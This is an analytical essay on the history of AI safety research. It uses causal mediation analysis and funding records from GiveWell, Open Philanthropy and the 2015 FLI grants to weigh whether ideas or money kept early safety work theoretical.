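The average chance of an experiment with the old framing is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. With the different framing it is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 50% = 36%. Changing the framing, including the consequences of that change, therefore adds 30 percentage points, which statisticians call the total effect.

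Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, worked out how to divide a total effect by route in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). To find the direct effect, he changes the cause but keeps the mediator at whatever level it would have had without the change. Here the group adopts the different framing, but has only the resources it would have had anyway. For the indirect effect he does the opposite. The group keeps its old framing but gets the resources that a different framing would have brought it. If *Y* is the chance of an experiment, *r* stands for the level of resources, and nothing confounds the relationships, the formulas are:

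Direct effect = Σ [*Y*(new, *r*) − *Y*(old, *r*)] × P(*r* | old)

Indirect effect = Σ *Y*(old, *r*) × [P(*r* | new) − P(*r* | old)]

Each effect is a sum over both levels of resources. The direct effect is 10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 16 points. The indirect effect is 5 × (0.4 − 0.8) + 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2 points. Together they total 18 points, which leaves 12 of the 30 points unexplained.

The missing 12 points arise because the new framing both brings in resources and makes them more useful. Pearl's two effects add up to the total when effects are linear, but not in general. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) defines the indirect effect slightly differently, so that the group already has the new framing when its resources change. The indirect effect is then 14 points, and 16 + 14 = 30. But the effects add up only because this definition counts the direct effect first and includes the shared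 12 points in the indirect one, so the split still depends on the order.

VanderWeele's fullest treatment keeps four parts separate:

| Source of framing's effect | Points |
|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction | 10 |
| Interaction with resources the group would have had anyway | 6 |
| Mediation alone | 2 |
| Mediation and interaction together | 12 |

This is more informative than two shares, but it divides up only the effect of framing, so it has no row for the resource explanation.

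Each route can even appear to have no effect on its own. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example about a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. A group would be in the same position if it could only get an engineer by changing its ideas, and would only use the engineer if it had changed them.

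### What goes wrong when a comparison holds funding constant

A useful test of the framing explanation is to compare groups with equal budgets but different ideas. If the ideas still make a difference, framing mattered. But the test is narrower than it seems, because it only covers cases where budgets are equal.

In the example, the different framing adds only 10 points among groups without the extra resources, against a total effect of 30. This comparison leaves out the benefit of the money that the ideas would have attracted, because it only includes groups that didn't get any. Most early groups were poor, so a historian would mostly be making this comparison. Among the few groups with more resources, the different framing adds 40 points, more than the total effect.

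The historian also cannot recover the hidden part by subtraction. The overview *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when cause and mediator interact, subtracting such a fixed-funding effect from the total gives a number with no meaningful causal interpretation. In the example, the subtraction gives 20 points for the poor groups and −10 for the rich ones. Taken literally, the −10 would mean that ideas discouraged experiments by attracting money.

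Holding funding constant can also create differences between groups that were not there before. Suppose two groups have the same budget in 2015, but only one has ideas that donors like. The other must have raised its money some other way, perhaps through a well-connected founder, who may also be good at recruiting engineers. Comparing the two groups would then partly mean comparing their founders. VanderWeele explains that if a cause and another factor both influence the mediator (here, funding), the two will be associated among cases with the same level of the mediator, even if neither affects the other.

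VanderWeele shows how badly this can go with a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Patients randomly assigned to the therapy had fewer symptoms three months later, but they were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. The researchers wanted to know whether the therapy worked only by getting people to take their pills. A simple analysis that included pill use suggested that antidepressants made depression worse. Pill use was not randomly assigned, and VanderWeele thinks the likely reason for this result is that people with harder lives, such as those who had lost someone, were more likely to take antidepressants.

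According to VanderWeele, dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts requires four assumptions. For framing and resources, a historian would have to rule out any unmeasured factor that influences:

- both framing and experiments;
- both resources and experiments;
- both framing and resources.

The fourth assumption is that framing does not affect any factor that influences both resources and experiments. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the first three come close to assuming that both the cause and the mediator are as good as randomly assigned among otherwise similar cases. Recording founders' backgrounds and comparing similar cases would help, but ideas and grants were not assigned at random in 2013.

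VanderWeele gives a formula for how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to explain a difference between groups. Suppose groups with the different framing turn out to be twice as likely to run experiments as other groups with the same funding. An overlooked factor could explain the whole difference if it made experiments about 3.4 times as likely and was about 3.4 times as common among the groups with the different framing. Having a founder from a machine learning laboratory could plausibly matter that much. The formula also relies on the fourth assumption, which fits this history worst.

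### Ideas and money over several years

The diagram has arrows from framing to resources and from resources to framing. Without dates, these arrows form a loop, which makes it hard to say what causes what. Adding dates removes the loop because every arrow then points forward in time. Ideas in 2013 affect money in 2014, which affects ideas in 2015.

Dating the factors shows why the fourth assumption fails. Ideas in 2014 are partly a result of money in 2013 and partly a cause of money in 2015. Estimating the full effect of the 2013 money requires letting the 2014 ideas vary, because they are a mediator, but estimating the effect of the 2015 money requires holding them constant, because they are a confounder. An ordinary comparison of groups by their funding over the whole period can't do both. Statisticians have methods for this problem, but those methods need many more groups than the few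 that worked on AI safety. VanderWeele notes that the fourth assumption becomes less plausible the more time passes between the cause and the mediator, and here the gap is several years.

A loop can also erase the evidence of how it started. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one index measures how far a group's ideas have moved towards deep learning, and another measures how much money the group has for machine learning staff. In 2012 something raises the ideas index by 1. Every year, each index rises by half the other's value.

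| Year | Ideas | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2015 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 2016 | 2.56 | 2.5 |

If the original push had gone to money instead, the two columns would swap, and the group would have reached 2016 with 2.5 for ideas and 2.56 for money. Nobody looking at the group in 2016 could tell which had happened. If the yearly influence were a tenth rather than a half, the 2016 values would be about 1.06 and 0.4, and the starting point would still be easy to see. How well the causes can be separated therefore depends on how strongly ideas and money influenced each other, and evidence from the first year or two is more useful than evidence from the end.

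### Questions that do have answers

Asking only what a particular change would have done in a particular group in a particular year avoids most of these difficulties. The answer is the difference between two cells of the table, and finding it doesn't require dividing up the 30 points that belong to both causes.

Pearl calls the effect of changing one factor while fixing another at a chosen level a controlled direct effect. VanderWeele says it is often more relevant to policy than other kinds of direct effect. Estimating it requires only the first two of his four assumptions, so researchers can sometimes estimate it even when the fourth fails. Any claim about its size has to include the chosen level, as in "framing mattered by 10 points in a group without engineers."

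For example, the framing explanation predicts that MIRI would have gone on proving theorems in 2013 if it had gained two machine learning engineers but kept the same ideas. If that is right, the upper right cell of the table is close to the upper left for MIRI, though perhaps not for other groups. A university machine learning group already had engineers and processors in 2013. If the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) would have led it to run safety experiments then, ideas were what that group lacked, but this would not settle the question for MIRI.

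The answers also depend on the year. The tools behind the 2017 experiment were so recent that an engineer hired in 2013 would have made less difference than the same engineer hired in 2017, even in a group with the same ideas.

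## How ideas influenced money and hiring, and how money influenced ideas

A causal link between framing and resources is only a guess until someone can point to a grant, a hire or a change of mind that supports it. Funders often explained in writing why they gave or withheld money, but researchers seldom write that a salary changed what they believe. The influence of ideas on money is therefore easier to document than the influence of money on ideas, but it was not necessarily greater.

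### A donor who rejected the maximizer

GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, wrote that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was not a strong opportunity for donors who wanted to do good (GiveWell, 2010). In 2011, GiveWell's co-director, Holden Karnofsky, discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters. Tallinn asked for more tools to make AI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what people expected, but he did not persuade Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011).

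*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell still wouldn't recommend the institute, and much of the explanation concerned the utility-maximizer framing. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed an advanced AI would have a central utility function. He pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and then displays it, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking that route. He described such software as first calculating which action would maximize some quantity. A "tool" then displays the calculation, whereas an "agent" carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always choose to build the tool, so he thought a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

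Karnofsky also doubted that theory could make a maximizer safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a proof that the machine's goals were friendly, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comment in which the decision theorist Wei Dai noted that cryptographers still find errors in their security proofs after decades of practice.

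Karnofsky added that if new arguments changed his mind, he would probably try to raise more money for the institute. He was saying plainly that its access to money depended on ideas. But he had other complaints, including that the institute had features he associated with ineffective organizations. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who published a critical history of the field in 2026, quotes a later recollection in which Karnofsky called the lack of impressive endorsements the most important fact about the institute. With a different picture of AI but the same management and no impressive endorsements, the institute might still have got nothing. So there is good evidence that its framing lost it support, but only weak evidence that the lost money would have been enough to hire engineers.

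Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that many of the complaints about its past competence were right and said that comprehensive changes were under way. Yudkowsky thought he had to answer the tool AI argument personally, and he defended the institute's view of AI in a separate reply. Two years later, the institute announced the agent foundations agenda. At least in this case, withholding money did not change the institute's ideas. Karnofsky's alternative view has also had a mixed record, since large language models have made the line between tools and agents very blurred.

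### Reasons for a small grant

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that became the field's largest funder from about 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, which MIRI (2016) said was the largest grant it had ever received. Together with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, the grant would help MIRI double its research team again.

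Open Philanthropy, the funder, was much less enthusiastic. It wrote that it had made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research." It had found the work so hard to evaluate that it organized a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI had chosen as among its best. All five were in agent foundations.

The summary of the decision in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) states more bluntly that technical advisers thought MIRI's agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other kinds of research. There was also a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within the next 20 years. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because its research might improve, partly because it had been early to state the problem of giving machines the right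 values, and partly to increase the supply of safety research.

The reviewers' judgment about deep learning is conditional, so it is hard to assign to one cause. Someone who expected deep learning to stall could have fully accepted that judgment and still made a large grant. The size of the grant therefore depended both on MIRI's framing and on a forecast about technology that had become much easier to believe after the Atari and Go results. The same agenda might have received a more favorable review in 2012, though nobody with this much money was reviewing it then.

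When Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, it explained why its earlier grant had been small. It had not been convinced that MIRI's approach was valuable relative to other research, and it had struggled to judge the technical quality of the results. It had also worried that a large grant from a funder that had made few others in the field could look like a stronger endorsement than it intended (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). That worry had little to do with how MIRI pictured AI. The difficulty of judging quality was partly due to that picture, since a theorem about an ideal reasoner can't be checked against a benchmark score.

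These documents are among the strongest evidence in this history that ideas influenced money. The people who made the decision wrote them near the time, before they could know how the research would turn out. MIRI's staff reviewed the 2016 page before publication, which probably kept it fair but may have softened it. The documents are weaker evidence about the delay, because MIRI announced the grant in September 2016, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared. Only GiveWell's refusals in 2010 and 2012 came early enough to have contributed to the delay.

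### A funder's staff judge the framing

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", one part of MIRI's agenda. This research aimed to work out how to build agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says it emphasizes this topic for a practical reason, because it produced the most questions people could already work on.

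Dewey presented his post as his current thinking and invited comments. He observed that the approach had not gained much support among AI researchers, so he did not expect it to attract many new people to the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size at the time.

Dewey reasoned that MIRI's ideas appealed to few machine learning researchers, which made MIRI less useful as a recruiter and so weakened the case for funding it. Ngo objects that Dewey was deferring to the research taste of people who didn't yet take the danger seriously. That is a good reason to doubt popularity as a test of whether an idea is true, but a weaker objection to using it to predict recruitment, which was the question Dewey was answering at that point.

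The safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued in the same year for treating the field's research as a portfolio. In her view, MIRI's work was controversial but helped to cover the possibilities, because it rested on assumptions that nobody else was exploring. A funder can accept both Dewey's doubts and Krakovna's argument, but would still have to decide what share of the portfolio should go to work that is unlikely to succeed.

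### Hiring through logic

MIRI's framing also influenced whom it looked for. In October 2013 Karnofsky asked its leaders who was doing what (Open Philanthropy, 2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in "Friendly AI" as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser and two colleagues were running the workshops, which included approaching technical people who might want to attend. Paul Christiano was developing some work in mathematical logic from a November 2012 workshop.

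That work led to a 2013 paper on how far a logical system that deals in probabilities can describe the truth of its own statements. According to Ngo, a logic professor told him recently that the result should be in every logic textbook. The workshops succeeded at finding mathematical talent, but MIRI's organizers had less reason to expect them to find someone who could train a neural network. Even an early research associate who was working at Google later recalled joining in the hope of doing decision-theory mathematics, finding less of it than expected and leaving later that year. This is one person's memory, but it fits a group that advertised itself through unsolved problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky's other major recruiting tool, a novel-length piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking, presumably appealed to much the same people.

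The framing was probably partly responsible for the shortage of machine learning staff, since MIRI mostly looked elsewhere and in 2015 still wanted new researchers for its existing list of problems. But machine learning researchers might not have come even if MIRI had asked them, because many thought the subject absurd. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that most of the researchers he met there regarded even the company's own mission of building general AI as an eccentricity. If so, a small charity had poor prospects of hiring such people in 2013, whatever it believed.

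MIRI's job advertisements and refused offers from 2012 to 2015 would help settle the question. If MIRI advertised for a machine learning engineer and found no suitable applicants, that would favour the resource explanation, whereas never advertising for one would favour the framing explanation. Nobody seems to have collected this evidence, so we know more about whom MIRI sought than about whom it could have hired.

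Later recruitment shows that money was an obstacle for at least some people. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) records a grant of $150,000 for stipends and guidance to programmers and other technically skilled people considering a move into AI risk work. MIRI believed the stipends would make it easier for them to leave their jobs. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2019, it listed summer fellowships, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the planned activities. So MIRI kept using workshops to find people, though it was now also looking for programmers.

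Recruits could abandon the ideas that had brought them in. Christiano had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted many of these discussions, and he wrote several agent foundations papers. He then became the best-known advocate of working on deep learning. A group that selected people for mathematical ability had helped to develop one of the leaders of that shift, so its hiring methods alone can't explain why its research stayed theoretical.

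### Fear of AI as a source of money

Ideas about AI risk also raised money, and by far the largest sums went to companies that trained neural networks. In an early case, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that MIRI and Thiel hosted together, apparently in 2010. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel. Thiel's firm did invest, although Mallaby credits one of its partners, Luke Nosek, with driving the first investment. DeepMind might have got the money without the introduction, and the evidence is mostly memories collected many years later. Still, Yudkowsky, the most prominent advocate of the maximizer picture, seems to have given a little help to the company that made deep reinforcement learning famous.

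OpenAI is a better documented case. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that year with pledges of a billion dollars. Musk had already attended conferences on AI risk, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had introduced many people in Silicon Valley to the subject.

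The email was written at the time, so it is more valuable than an interview given after OpenAI became famous. But it was also a pitch to Musk, a rich man who feared AI, so it is doubtful evidence of Altman's own motives. Ngo reads it as a mistake about how to prevent a bad outcome, while one commenter on Ngo's history thought Altman had just seen a chance to advance himself. The link between ideas and money is fairly strong either way, because either Altman's sincere concern about AI helped to create OpenAI, or he used that concern because he expected it to move Musk. Other motives, such as rivalry with Google, were obviously also present.

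Altman argues only that somebody will build powerful AI, and doesn't mention a machine that maximizes a utility function. His email therefore shows that concern about AI attracted resources, but it is much weaker evidence that the maximizer framing did. *Superintelligence* had presented the two together, but donors could easily adopt the concern without the theory.

Karnofsky changed his mind in a similar way. By Ngo's account, he was persuaded to take the risk seriously because prominent people, including some machine learning researchers, received Bostrom's book favourably. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for AI safety in 2015. If so, the older theorists' ideas helped to release money that went mostly to other people. The framing may have reduced MIRI's funding while increasing the field's, so whether it caused a shortage of resources depends on whether we count MIRI's resources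 or the whole field's.

### Ngo's case that money and prestige changed the ideas

Ngo's series of posts is about influence in the other direction. In *What just happened?* (2026) and the essay that opens the series, he argues that AI safety gave up a difficult scientific aim in exchange for prestige, jobs and acceptance. Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does research in agent foundations. He admits that his argument could look like promoting his own subject, but says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field.

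Ngo first credits the early researchers with taking simple ideas seriously enough to build on them, as Omohundro did in his 2008 argument about goal-seeking machines. He believes that science advances through new concepts of this sort, and that academic machine learning discouraged them by demanding work in paper-sized units, each defended by an experiment or a proof, which limited people to studying what they could already measure or prove.

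Next came the search for approval. He argues that Open Philanthropy's grants followed conventional prestige, and gives the amounts:

- In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which organizes conferences on AI risk, received about twice what MIRI got the following year.
- At around the time of MIRI's first grant, a new centre led by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, received about ten times as much as MIRI.
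- In 2017, MIRI's $3.75 million compared with almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI, which also gave Karnofsky a seat on its board.

A funder with no interest in prestige could have given the same amounts. If Open Philanthropy's advisers thought deep learning was the most likely route to advanced AI, they would have favoured people who worked on it, and most of those people were at universities and well-known companies. We therefore can't tell from the pattern of grants whether the advisers respected credentials or agreed with the recipients about the technology.

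Open Philanthropy's advisers were themselves part of the turn to deep learning. In its write-up of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The same few people were supplying the ideas, advising on the money and receiving some of it, so nobody can treat the grants as an outside influence on the field's thinking. The disclosure doesn't show that friendship decided anything.

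In the last step of his argument, Ngo describes the new outlook inside the companies, which he calls "pragmatic alignment". People were ready to accept almost any argument that a project would make AI safer, and reluctant to criticize those who misused such arguments. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and remembers John Schulman, who led the work, presenting it as a contribution to safety, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined the project, and OpenAI later used much of its code in ChatGPT.

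The argument about honesty may have been sincere, but Ngo needs to show that people found it more convincing because a powerful company was paying them to work on the project. He concedes that it's hard to know why any particular person accepted an argument. His most concrete evidence is that he once voted strongly against a post criticizing the field's silence about AI companies. When he rediscovered the vote, he thought he had cast it out of fear that criticism would alienate OpenAI. The vote was recorded at the time, but the motive is a recollection. The episode is also evidence about what people were willing to say in public, which an employer can influence more easily than what they believe.

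The series plan includes a post called "Conforming to the ML Community", on attempts to recruit mainstream machine learning researchers and the downsides of those attempts. Ngo had already stated the core of this complaint in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), where "ontology" means the set of basic concepts a group uses to describe the world. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, had made a significant mistake by pushing safety researchers to engage with machine learning's concepts.

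Other reporting suggests less conformity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that created a parallel system for sharing knowledge because many of its members thought there was too little time for ordinary papers. But safety researchers could ignore machine learning's journals and still adopt its methods. The article also reports that some researchers outside the companies feel their work is less relevant without access to the models, which is a better clue to how resources influence ideas. They may drop a question because they lack access and then come to regard it as unimportant.

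### Replies to Ngo

Wei Dai thought Ngo had the wrong starting point. He believed that people are generally bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI had been bad at them before any large donor arrived. He pointed to MIRI's plan for a small team to build a self-improving Friendly AI. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and a former MIRI researcher who told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at general AI. Another commenter doubted this, recalling that Yudkowsky had described losing hope in 2015. Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents, while the alternative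 was to spend heavily on systems nobody understood. Dai's evidence about 2016 is secondhand, but he makes a useful wider point that if the early field was already making serious mistakes, its later mistakes aren't evidence that money had corrupted its thinking.

Several others questioned whether anything had been lost. One commenter considered the outlook of Amodei and Christiano "resoundingly vindicated by events", and Ngo accepts that events have so far borne out Christiano's forecast about prosaic AI. On that view, both researchers and money may have moved to neural networks because the evidence changed. Another commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for a theory resembling physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton.

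A different reply doesn't require anyone to change their mind. This commenter argued that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, and that publicity about advanced AI was bound to inspire some people to race towards it. The founders of AI companies would then naturally be people who either doubted the danger or thought that winning the race was the best way to manage it. This is selection, in which people with certain views join a group and change its average opinion. A sudden increase in jobs could therefore transform the field's ideas even if nobody in it changed their opinions. To distinguish selection from changes of mind, a historian would have to follow named researchers from before their first grant or company job. Ngo's series gives this sort of detail for only a few.

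The dates also limit how far funding can explain the turn. Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment and *Concrete Problems* both appeared in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. That grant can't have inspired them, though OpenAI already employed some of the people involved. Funding probably did more to spread the new approach than to start it.

### Whether deep learning strengthened the maximizer picture

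The technology could also have influenced the framing. After the Atari and Go results, the most impressive AI systems pursued reward, and a researcher could see them as something like maximizers. A critic of the field's philosophical habits suggested that several of these habits came largely from the recent successes of deep reinforcement learning. Before those successes, much AI research had relied on logic and planning, and the critic worried that alignment researchers were too easily influenced by whatever was popular. One person who replied accepted the general point but thought the influence came from deep learning as a whole.

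Deep reinforcement learning can't have created the framing, because Bostrom described his paperclip machine in 2003 and Omohundro made his argument in 2008, years before the Atari results of 2013. But it may have sustained the framing or made it respectable to people who trained neural networks.

Deep reinforcement learning and the maximizer picture may also share an origin. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was an early commenter on LessWrong and had worked on a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter, who created AIXI, an ideal agent that maximizes reward. The picture of intelligence as the pursuit of reward was therefore circulating among both safety theorists and the founders of the company that made deep reinforcement learning famous. One commenter on Ngo's series suggested that expected utility theory had plausibly accelerated reinforcement learning by making reward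 a meaningful concept. Nobody has traced these influences carefully, so the case that deep learning reinforced the maximizer picture still rests mostly on plausible timing.

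## What researchers did after safety grants arrived

Grants and papers both have dates, so we can check whether researchers turned to deep learning soon after receiving funding for AI safety work. Three programs funded dozens of researchers between 2015 and 2022, so they are a broader test than one donor's dealings with MIRI.

### How the timing test works

If lack of money held researchers back, deep learning work should appear one to three years after a grant, whoever receives it. Hiring a student or an engineer takes some months, getting experiments working takes perhaps a year, and writing a paper and getting it through review takes several more months. If framing held them back, grants should lead to more of the work recipients were already doing.

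The test requires knowing what each recipient worked on before, how much money arrived, and what the recipient published afterwards. The earlier work matters most, because the two explanations disagree about only some recipients:

| Recipient | If money was the constraint | If framing was the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist who pictures AI as a utility maximizer | Starts experiments on neural networks | Proves more theorems |
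| Researcher who already trains neural networks | Runs more experiments on neural networks | Runs more experiments on neural networks |

A grant to someone in the second row doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The size of the grant also matters, because a grant too small to pay an engineer provides no evidence about whether an engineer would have made a difference.

### The 2015 grants and where they went

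In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk promised $10 million for research. When the institute asked for proposals, 300 researchers requested $105 million, and 37 teams were to share $7.1 million, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. But the amounts listed for the individual teams add up to about $6.7 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million.

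The largest grant, $1.5 million, funded a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom. Four smaller grants paid for conferences and education, and the other 32 went to research projects. The Future of Life Institute (2015) had invited work in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods as well as AI, so the recipients came from many fields. The table sorts the 32 projects by main method, based mostly on the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

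| Main method or subject | Projects | Amount | Share of project money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 2 | $0.14 million | 3% |
| Neural network model of the brain | 1 | $0.10 million | 2% |
| Other machine learning | 6 | $1.26 million | 26% |
| Proof, planning, game theory and other AI methods | 14 | $2.31 million | 49% |
| Law, economics, ethics and forecasting | 9 | $0.95 million | 20% |

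Some of these placements are debatable. For example, Daniel Weld of the University of Washington proposed ethical limits for planning programs but also mentioned reinforcement learning and Atari games. Moving a few such projects would change the middle rows much more than the first.

One of the two deep learning projects came from Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech, who received $121,642 to study when an image-recognition network will be wrong. He belongs in the second row of the test. The other came from Kaj Sotala, who received $20,000 and is a more interesting case because he had written about AI risk for MIRI. He proposed testing whether deep learning could teach a machine moral concepts. So at least one person from the older safety community was ready to try deep learning in 2015 for very little money. But his plan included a literature review as well as experiments, and a proposal is weaker evidence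 than a finished experiment.

### What the 2015 recipients published

By the end of 2016 the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). The first 15 works in its alphabetical list, from Achim to Garrabrant, are a convenient sample, and none is an experiment on a deep network. Six are about logic, planning, game theory or probabilistic reasoning, five are about machine learning without deep networks, and four are about law, ethics or policy.

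Most of these researchers continued their earlier work. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon, whose software had helped to verify an aircraft collision avoidance system, published a logic for checking such proofs. MIRI's researchers published an algorithm for estimating how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, a problem from their 2014 agenda. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind came closer to the new methods. They worked out how to stop a reinforcement learner from taking interruptions into account in its decisions, the old off-switch problem applied to a system that learns.

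A sample of 15 could easily miss a few deep learning papers. If the full list had 43 papers, four of them on deep networks, and alphabetical order had nothing to do with subject, the chance of finding none in 15 would be about 17%. With eight such papers, it would be about 2%. The sample is therefore decent evidence that recipients did not quickly shift a fifth or more of their output to deep learning, but it could easily have missed a smaller shift.

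The annual report also came too early to settle the matter. Most projects were due to start by September 2015, so only about 16 months had passed by the end of 2016, and a three-year lag would run to late 2018. Two later papers seem at first to support the money explanation. Paul Christiano had received $50,000 to study how an AI system could act as a human overseer would have wanted, and in June 2017 he and his colleagues published a paper on learning from human preferences. By then he was at OpenAI, and its engineers and computers probably contributed much more to the paper than the grant did.

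Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 to develop methods that would cope with unfamiliar conditions. His public summary did not mention deep networks. In January 2018 he, his student Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt published a way to prove that a small neural network would resist certain altered images, but the network had only one hidden layer, so it was barely deep. Liang was already a machine learning professor, though, and the altered-image problem was popular in his field by then.

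### Why the 2015 grants fit both explanations

A grant pays for a particular proposal. If Platzer had taken money for verification and spent it on training image classifiers, the institute could reasonably have complained. The recipients therefore kept to their proposed work partly because of the grant terms, and would have done much the same whether they were short of money or attached to their ideas.

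The grants were also small. Many of the three-year projects had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The institute also paid multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for recipients to plan their hiring. With $60,000 a year, a theorist who had never trained a neural network would have struggled to hire someone with that experience.

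Lack of money may have kept some deep learning work out of the program. On the advice of expert reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and ten of the 32 projects were below that figure. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought these withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, but it hadn't been able to ask the applicants why they withdrew. If its guess is right, a test that looks only at recipients misses the researchers for whom money mattered most.

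Relabelling can also bias the test toward either explanation. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some proposals nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. A logician who gives old work a new title has the same publication record as one who doesn't change topics because of how they picture AI, so relabelling can make the framing explanation look stronger. When a vision researcher adds a paragraph about safety to a paper on neural networks, the grant seems to have produced deep learning work, which favours the resources explanation.

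Open Philanthropy considered nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the program. It thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have happened anyway. Eight further grants went to people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work even without a grant.

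Many of the early safety theorists had ties to that movement, so most of the recipients whose choices could best distinguish framing from resources were probably among those eight. If they would have done the same work without the grants, the money hardly changed what they could do, and the timing test provides little evidence. Open Philanthropy didn't name the projects and said it had little confidence in some of these judgements.

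### Separating the grants from AlphaGo

AlphaGo's win came about six months after most of the 2015 projects were due to start. Over the same years, computing was getting cheaper and software for training networks was improving. A recipient who took up deep learning in 2017 could have been responding to any of these changes, so comparing the same person's work before and after a grant isn't enough to show that the grant caused the shift.

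The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a similar group that received no grant. The rejected applicants of 2015 are the obvious choice. If *R* is the share of recipients' papers that use deep networks, and *A* is the same share for rejected applicants, then:

Effect of the grant = (*R* after − *R* before) − (*A* after − *A* before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recipients went from 10% to 40% and rejected applicants from 10% to 32%. Recipients gained 30 percentage points, but rejected applicants gained 22 without the grant. The estimated effect of the grant is therefore 30 − 22 = 8 points, and the other 22 reflect changes that affected both groups.

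This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants, but funders tend to pick people who are already moving toward deep learning. If recipients' share had risen by 6 points in the years before the grant and rejected applicants' by 2, the difference between them would already have been growing by 4 points. If it had kept growing at the same rate for an equal period afterwards, only 4 of the 8 points could be attributed to the grants.

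There is some evidence of such selection in 2015. Dario Amodei, who would become a leading figure in the turn to deep learning and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He argued for 11 proposals that might otherwise have been rejected in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four eventually received money, but Open Philanthropy didn't disclose whether those four were about deep learning.

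The program may also have influenced rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy thought one benefit of the program was getting researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might do about safety, and everyone who wrote a proposal had to do that. If some rejected applicants went on to work on safety anyway, subtracting their change from the grantees' would understate the grants' effect.

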